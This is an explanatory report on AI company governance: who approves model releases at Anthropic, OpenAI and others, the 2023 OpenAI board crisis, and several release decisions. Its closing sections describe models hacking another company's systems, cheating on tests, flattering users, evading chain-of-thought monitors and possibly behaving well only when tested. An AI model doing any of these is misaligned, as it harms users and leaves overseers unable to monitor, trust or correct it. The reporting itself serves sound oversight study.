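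That month the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The advisory group needs such staff to supply its evidence, so losing them would weaken it even if its formal powers stayed the same.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. Both have to approve, so the officer appears to have a veto. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a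 disagreement between them and does not specify who can dismiss the officer.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission, normally receive the report only after the two people deciding on a release have approved it. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people deciding on the release, would presumably judge whether it does, because the officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer would therefore also decide whether anyone else had to approve the release.

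According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This gives the trustees a source of information besides management, but the review may arrive after a model is already on sale. Reviewers may get the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

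The trust's strongest power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic proposed a new charter in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The charter would let the trust elect most of the directors, although one seat would need additional approval, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Outside investors could sue to enforce the trust's terms only after holding at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year.

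Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, the chief executive who approves a release belongs to the group that could overrule the trust that chooses most of his board.

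### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies came closer to making a pause automatic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI policy, the company had promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standards on its own.

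Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

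Semafor's headline writer chose the less flattering reading, that Anthropic loosened its rules so as not to slow down. Judging risk by comparison with rivals also creates a problem. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist could use another, so each company can truthfully argue that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger, and all five stay on sale. Two months before Anthropic's revision, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip.

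The revision also changed what people inside Anthropic would argue about. Under the old policy, a safety specialist who wanted to stop a launch could show that a required safeguard was missing. Under the new one, Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This is a much broader judgment, and it usually belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

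But the old brake was never entirely automatic, because Anthropic could change the conditions that triggered it. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for dangerous models to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. In 2024, it had also reported finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

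The current policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit, as it did in November 2026, but outsiders have less basis for holding it to account if it decides not to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the frameworks these three companies published in 2025, it is harder to find a person who decides. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would require an "appropriate" governance body to accept the safety case before the general release of any model that had reached one of its danger thresholds. Its February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve a plan for handling such a model, but joined them with "and/or", so a reader could not tell which had to agree.

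Under Meta's framework, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with other reviewers if needed, and an unnamed leadership team was responsible for approval. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and hacking, but did not name a body that had to approve a release. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk each run their company and control it as shareholders, so a board that overruled either of them could expect him to replace its members.

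| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does the overruling body have its own staff and information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | It can demand reports, but executives brief it and the framework gives it no testing staff |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers; the board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Both receive the report and internal criticism; the trust can request an outside review |
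| Google DeepMind (2025) | Teams that prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | An unnamed leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners manage particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### How the frameworks scored

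*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025. It scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, with some criteria weighted more heavily than others. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

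The median governance score was 20%, while a company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap of 55 percentage points was much larger than the gaps for identifying, analysing or treating risks, which ranged from 22 to 33 points. One likely reason is that companies can adopt other industries' long-established ways of assigning responsibility, such as appointing a risk officer, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI.

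Only Anthropic described such an officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, mentioned a similar role and scored 25%. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether colleagues follow the rules. The researchers found that most companies left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

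These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they do. At least three of the researchers helped write the standard they used, and the assessment was done before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also constrains a developer less if its framework promises less. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and such wording is hard to violate.

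The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code regulates a company's internal organisation in more detail than California's law does. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing risks, overseeing that work and checking it. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. But each company chooses those people, and the code does not require it to give any of them a veto. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

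### When the US government stepped in

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so on paper officials could examine a model but not forbid its sale.

The government took stronger action the same month, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This overruled Anthropic's decision to release the models, which stayed withdrawn until Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

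US officials intervened before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Officials were worried about how people could misuse such a capable model.

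OpenAI agreed to the request, but the request came 12 days after the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models off the market. Like the FDA in Carpenter's account, the government may now influence launches without giving an order. The FDA, however, has published standards and a known approval procedure. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore could not tell which officials would judge a model or what evidence would satisfy them.

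### The choices that remain open

Anthropic's policy often assigns the judgment of whether a threshold has been crossed to "we", leaving the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret the policy. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

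Both judgments can be right, but the difference affects who can check Anthropic's work. The policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that too much is missing. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading, the company can meet the threshold without any of its models triggering the review.

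The frameworks also give little help with dangers that nobody has listed, a weakness they share with BP's rule for cancelling the cement log. In SaferAI's assessment, most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Executives largely decide how much time and money safety work gets. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum length for testing. OpenAI's chief executive decides what resources to give safety work, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that resources are sufficient, but neither company has published a figure for how much is enough. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the people with the formal right to stop a launch may be unable to use it. Sharma proposes that boards have their finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, and that anyone who overrides a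 pause record the reasons before the release.

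## What happened when OpenAI's board used its formal power?

OpenAI's directors have the right to overrule its chief executive on safety, but directors seldom use such powers, so it is hard to know how effective they are. In November 2023, an earlier board used a stronger power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, and many of their private messages became public through the case.

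### Five days in November

A nonprofit with a six-member board governed all of OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Three members worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, who held no stake in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

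On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He quit the same day, and three colleagues followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

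Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and by his account the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

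On Sunday night the directors said they stood by their decision, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Within days, more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.

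Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would join him.

### Why the directors gave way

The directors' legal position was strong. A nonprofit corporation has no owners, so neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on who sat on the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board's main duties include choosing, judging and, if necessary, dismissing the chief executive. The law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

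Sutskever's vote had been essential. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and if Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several others left. When he changed sides on Monday, the three outsiders were still a majority of the remaining four directors. They could have kept their seats and upheld the dismissal, but almost nobody would have been left working at OpenAI.

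A threat to resign is usually weak because each employee fears being the only one to go. Nadella's offer removed most of that fear, since anyone who left would keep the same colleagues and the same boss. As more people signed, staying became riskier, because those who hadn't signed might be left at an empty company. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of the staff's power but poorer evidence of what each person thought of Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

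Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their holdings to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Press reports at the time said the deal would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, 0.01% of the company was worth $8.6 million. The buyers had little reason to pay this much for a company whose staff were leaving. It is hard to tell how far money influenced the signers, because people who believed in OpenAI's work also had reason to save it. Sutskever held a stake that he later valued at about $5 billion, but he testified that he had not worried about losing it. He told the court that he reversed course because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech.

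Microsoft had no seat on the board either, but it had invested $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Sutskever told the judge that having that kind of money or not was "the difference between an ant and a cat". Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and could not get clear reasons for it afterwards. He described his offer as a defensive move to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The offer made the staff's threat believable, and both sides in the negotiations knew it. On Sunday evening Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement "doesn't work" and they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

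### Who organised the revolt

Court exhibits show that senior executives, including Altman, were closely involved in the letter, which looked from outside like a spontaneous staff uprising. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked in one whether it was time to send the directors the letter. Murati thought it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman in control of the most advanced AI. Early on Monday she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

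Until Sunday night, Murati had been the board's choice to run the company. She had also supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever testified that she provided most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo he compiled for the three outside directors. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she never told her team how much she had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and didn't realize that she herself would shape the outcome.

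Murati gave a different explanation, testifying that she had criticised Altman's management but wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. By then she thought OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A manager can want her boss to change without wanting to lose him. The directors never showed her staff her evidence, so the staff were not asked to choose between it and Altman's word.

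That secrecy probably hurt the directors more than any other choice they made. They had 52 pages of complaints but published one sentence. The staff had to judge the dispute without knowing what Altman was supposed to have lied about, while Altman and Brockman could speak to them directly. McCauley testified that she heard secondhand that the two men were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup".

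### What the directors had not been told

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026), which covered the trial, reports that this did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT launched without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she had reason to help his case, but her account agrees with Toner's.

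According to Field, the directors also complained that Altman had lied or left out facts about OpenAI's safety processes and about his ownership of a fund that invested in start-ups under OpenAI's name. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lying, resistance to oversight and worries that senior staff had raised. Toner said that no single act caused the dismissal, and that it began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

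Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. One section alleged that Altman had misreported to Murati what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about sending a new model to the company's deployment safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. This appears to be the same episode that Murati described under oath, but the memo does not independently confirm her account, because Sutskever heard the story from her. He had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and admitted that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it. He also had not checked other stories in the memo with the people named in them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he replied, "didn't occur to me."

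Toner and McCauley had first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the board, so the general complaint does not depend on Murati alone. But on the incident that most directly concerned a safety review, three of the four directors who voted got their information from a colleague who had heard it second-hand.

### The case for Altman

Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also testified that watching his work nearly destroyed had felt like "an incredible betrayal" and that he could have had an easier life at Microsoft, California Insider reported.

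Altman has a strong complaint about procedure. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had sent the memo in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would otherwise find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Altman therefore had no chance to correct any errors in the memo.

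Some people on the other side had also quarreled with Altman. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told colleagues at Microsoft two days after the dismissal that Sutskever's disagreements with Altman had been growing and covered several subjects. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. That gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone, but also a reason to believe that he resisted oversight, since he was considering removing one of the people who oversaw him.

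WilmerHale's conclusions deserve some caution, as do those of the investigation that Merck's board commissioned. The firm reported to a committee of the new board, whose first three members Altman had proposed, and OpenAI released only the summary. Even so, the firm found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately in November 2023, so the complaint about candour was not a cover for something else. The trial did not settle whether the complaint was justified, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported.

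### Choosing the next board

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors with three Microsoft executives in a group text. GeekWire described the exchange after the court released the names. Scott wrote "strong, strong no" about Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director the following March.

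Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much control Microsoft had without any formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers "too risky", but Altman chose him anyway, after asking whether the Microsoft executives could "live with it". Altman complained about the arrangement in crude terms, but accepted a board that left him out and kept D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Judging by these disagreements, Microsoft had influence over who joined the board, Altman had more, and the departing directors still had enough power to bargain.

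None of the people Nadella suggested as directors had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up". Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, and OpenAI later created its separate safety committee.

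### Was this a safety decision?

WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the new directors repeated this finding in The Economist in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had argued there that AI companies could not govern themselves. Murati, whose evidence was a major factor in the dismissal, described her concerns as "completely management related".

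By the usual definition, nobody made a safety tradeoff that week. The directors did not delay a model or demand a safeguard, and no one has shown that they thought a product on sale was dangerous. Popular accounts of a fight between cautious scientists and a reckless businessman go well beyond the evidence.

But the finding is narrower than Toner's accusation that Altman kept the board uninformed. An uninformed board cannot make safety decisions. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed, and that the directors doubted their oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Reuters reported that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe, highly capable AI.

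Suppose the directors hear about one important launch in ten before it happens. They can overrule the chief executive on that one, but he has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the other nine, whatever the directors' legal rights. Asking for better information does not help if they distrust the person who provides it. Dismissing him is then the only power they can use without his cooperation, and it puts the whole company at risk over a complaint about what they were told.

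Musk's lawyers asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The assumption needed proof because Sutskever was uncertain about the review, but Schizer's reasoning doesn't depend on that proof. A false statement about a safety check matters because the next model may not be safe.

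The dismissal is therefore best understood as a dispute over who could decide later safety questions. The directors lost that dispute before any particular safety question came up.

### What the episode means for theories of engineers' power

Crozier and Hickson argued that people gain power when others depend on them and cannot replace them, which explains why the staff won. The directors could find another chief executive within three days, but not another 750 people who knew how to build and run OpenAI's models. The idea explains less well why the staff used their power to bring back the chief executive. Most of the engineers and other staff were on his side, and the outsiders with the least technical knowledge of the company tried to restrain him. Sociologists who study engineers often assume a different conflict, in which engineers want caution and managers want speed.

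Hopkins's argument about pay and reporting lines helps explain what happened at OpenAI. BP tied everyone's pay at a site to the site's results. OpenAI's staff similarly had a financial interest in the company's value, while the three outside directors had none. Sutskever was in an especially awkward position because he supervised Altman as a director and worked for him as chief scientist. If money explained the letter, people without a stake should have signed less often, but this is hard to test because about 97% of the staff signed, leaving few non-signers to compare.

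In Perrow's view, people at the top set the goals and others adapt to them. Whether that fits this case depends on who counts as the top. The directors had the highest formal rank and lost. The view fits if the top means Altman and Microsoft, but it can fit any outcome if we decide who was at the top afterwards. Some earlier evidence supports counting Altman as the top. In September 2022, Murati wrote in a document she shared with him that OpenAI's leading goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in his view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

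Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance applies better to the directors than to the engineers. Toner had grown so used to being told little that learning about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter did not surprise her, and the board did not dismiss Altman until a year later. A board can respond to the first omission by asking for a rule about notice, but after tolerating many, it has to explain why the latest one justifies firing someone.

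That weekend, it wasn't obvious how to follow the high-reliability researchers' advice to let whoever understands a problem best decide it. The directors knew their reasons for removing Altman but misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". The staff knew what the company would lose without Altman but had not seen the memo. Murati understood both the board's reasons and what the company would lose, and she would not publicly take the board's side.

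Employees would find it difficult to use this kind of power for safety. The threat to resign worked because nearly all of them joined it, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and reinstating Sam Altman protected the value of their equity. Twenty safety specialists who wanted to stop a launch would have none of these advantages and would have to persuade several hundred colleagues to risk their own money for a delay.

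## Who decided whether particular AI models were released?

Safety specialists who doubt a launch usually report a bad test result, ask for more time, or tell a manager that something about the model seems wrong. They rarely threaten to resign. Their chances of changing the decision depend on who else has the evidence, who set the launch date, and whether the person with the authority to refuse is willing to use it. Outsiders can answer some of these questions for eight release decisions between 2022 and 2026, using leaks and the companies' own announcements. The developers went ahead with four of the launches and delayed or cancelled the other four.

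### A test without the safety board

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such models before the public used them, but the board had not approved the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024. Kokotajlo had heard about it second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had used the early model and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft had no reason to invent this admission, so the basic facts are fairly certain.

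OpenAI's directors learned of this by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one.

Microsoft chose when to run the test and gave the people who could have refused it no chance to do so. According to Kokotajlo, they also did nothing afterwards to stop Microsoft from giving the new Bing to many more users. It is not publicly known which Microsoft manager started the test, or whether that manager knew about the review. The manager may have skipped it on purpose, which would have taken the decision away from the board, or may just not have been told about it.

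### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The safety team had about a week for tests meant to rule out catastrophic dangers. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that the team had finished them, but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

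Deepa Seetharaman gave a harsher account in the Wall Street Journal that September. She reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which started the day after the launch, and that staff had nine days and sometimes worked for 20 hours at a stretch. A later analysis reportedly found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" band, which did not prevent a launch under the framework then in force.

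The safety staff complained about the quality of the evidence. They had no test result that called for a delay, only reasons to think a week was too short to find one. This is a weak position when the release date is fixed, because the downside of waiting is certain and more time might turn up nothing. OpenAI's framework gave its leadership the final decision, so the people who set the date could also have moved it.

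### When testers disagreed with the numbers

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers raised a more specific objection to an update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had trained the update partly by using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and when OpenAI compared a small share of users who had it with everyone else, those users seemed to like it. The expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off.

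OpenAI launched the update on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a review that May, it wrote that it had faced a choice between good measurements and the testers' subjective doubts, and that launching had been "the wrong call".

Like Boisjoly before Challenger's launch, the testers could not quantify their concern. In OpenAI's case, though, the measurements were misleading. People tend to like flattery, so the fault that worried the testers probably raised the model's score with users. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so nobody had a measurement to set against that score.

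The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the doubts came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that the update had made people more likely to come back the next day. OpenAI's review did not name the person who weighed the team's opinion against those figures. In the review, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's judgment and the measurements looked good.

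OpenAI was able to reverse the launch in days because it ran the model on its own computers. This also made the launch less risky for whoever approved it, since they could expect to undo a mistake.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had said in June that the new model would come out just after 4 July, and he presented it himself in a livestream.

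xAI published no system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that its main rivals usually publish at launch. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation reckless. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself released a model without a system card that April. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published a report on the model in August, about six weeks after people had started using it.

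Because xAI kept the results secret at launch, outsiders could not tell whether anyone at the company had found a problem or had asked Musk to wait. He set the date and could have changed it. Of the four launches, this one drew the loudest criticism but provides the least evidence about the influence of safety staff.

### Altman delays an open model

Two days after Grok 4 came out, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay a model whose weights it planned to publish. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his safety reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

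Altman wanted time for more tests. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a criminal might do with the published weights. That version stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

It is unclear whether any safety specialist had to persuade Altman. OpenAI had no bad test result when he announced the delay, and he may have had other reasons for waiting, since a colleague who led the project said they wanted to be proud of the model on every measure. Still, Altman was prepared to miss a release date he had announced because the tests were unfinished, 14 months after OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests into about a week.

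### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for two reasons. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards it for success. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, though Astra had played no part in the break-in.

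The second reason was Astra's skill at hacking. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model was above the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model is above this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

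This reversed the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had failed to meet. Failing to show that Astra was below the threshold was enough to stop some of the work at OpenAI, so nobody had to show that it was above. Later tests confirmed that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of attacking known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, experts watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

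In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra was above the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

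The evidence for those safeguards was mixed. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking problems and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But that result doesn't rule out cheating elsewhere. A model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without cheating (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

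But OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out while it works, and Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, added that Astra was very aware of being tested and so might behave well only to pass. If so, its perfect record on the cheating test would be weaker evidence of good behavior outside tests, and the monitors would be less likely to detect that it behaved worse there.

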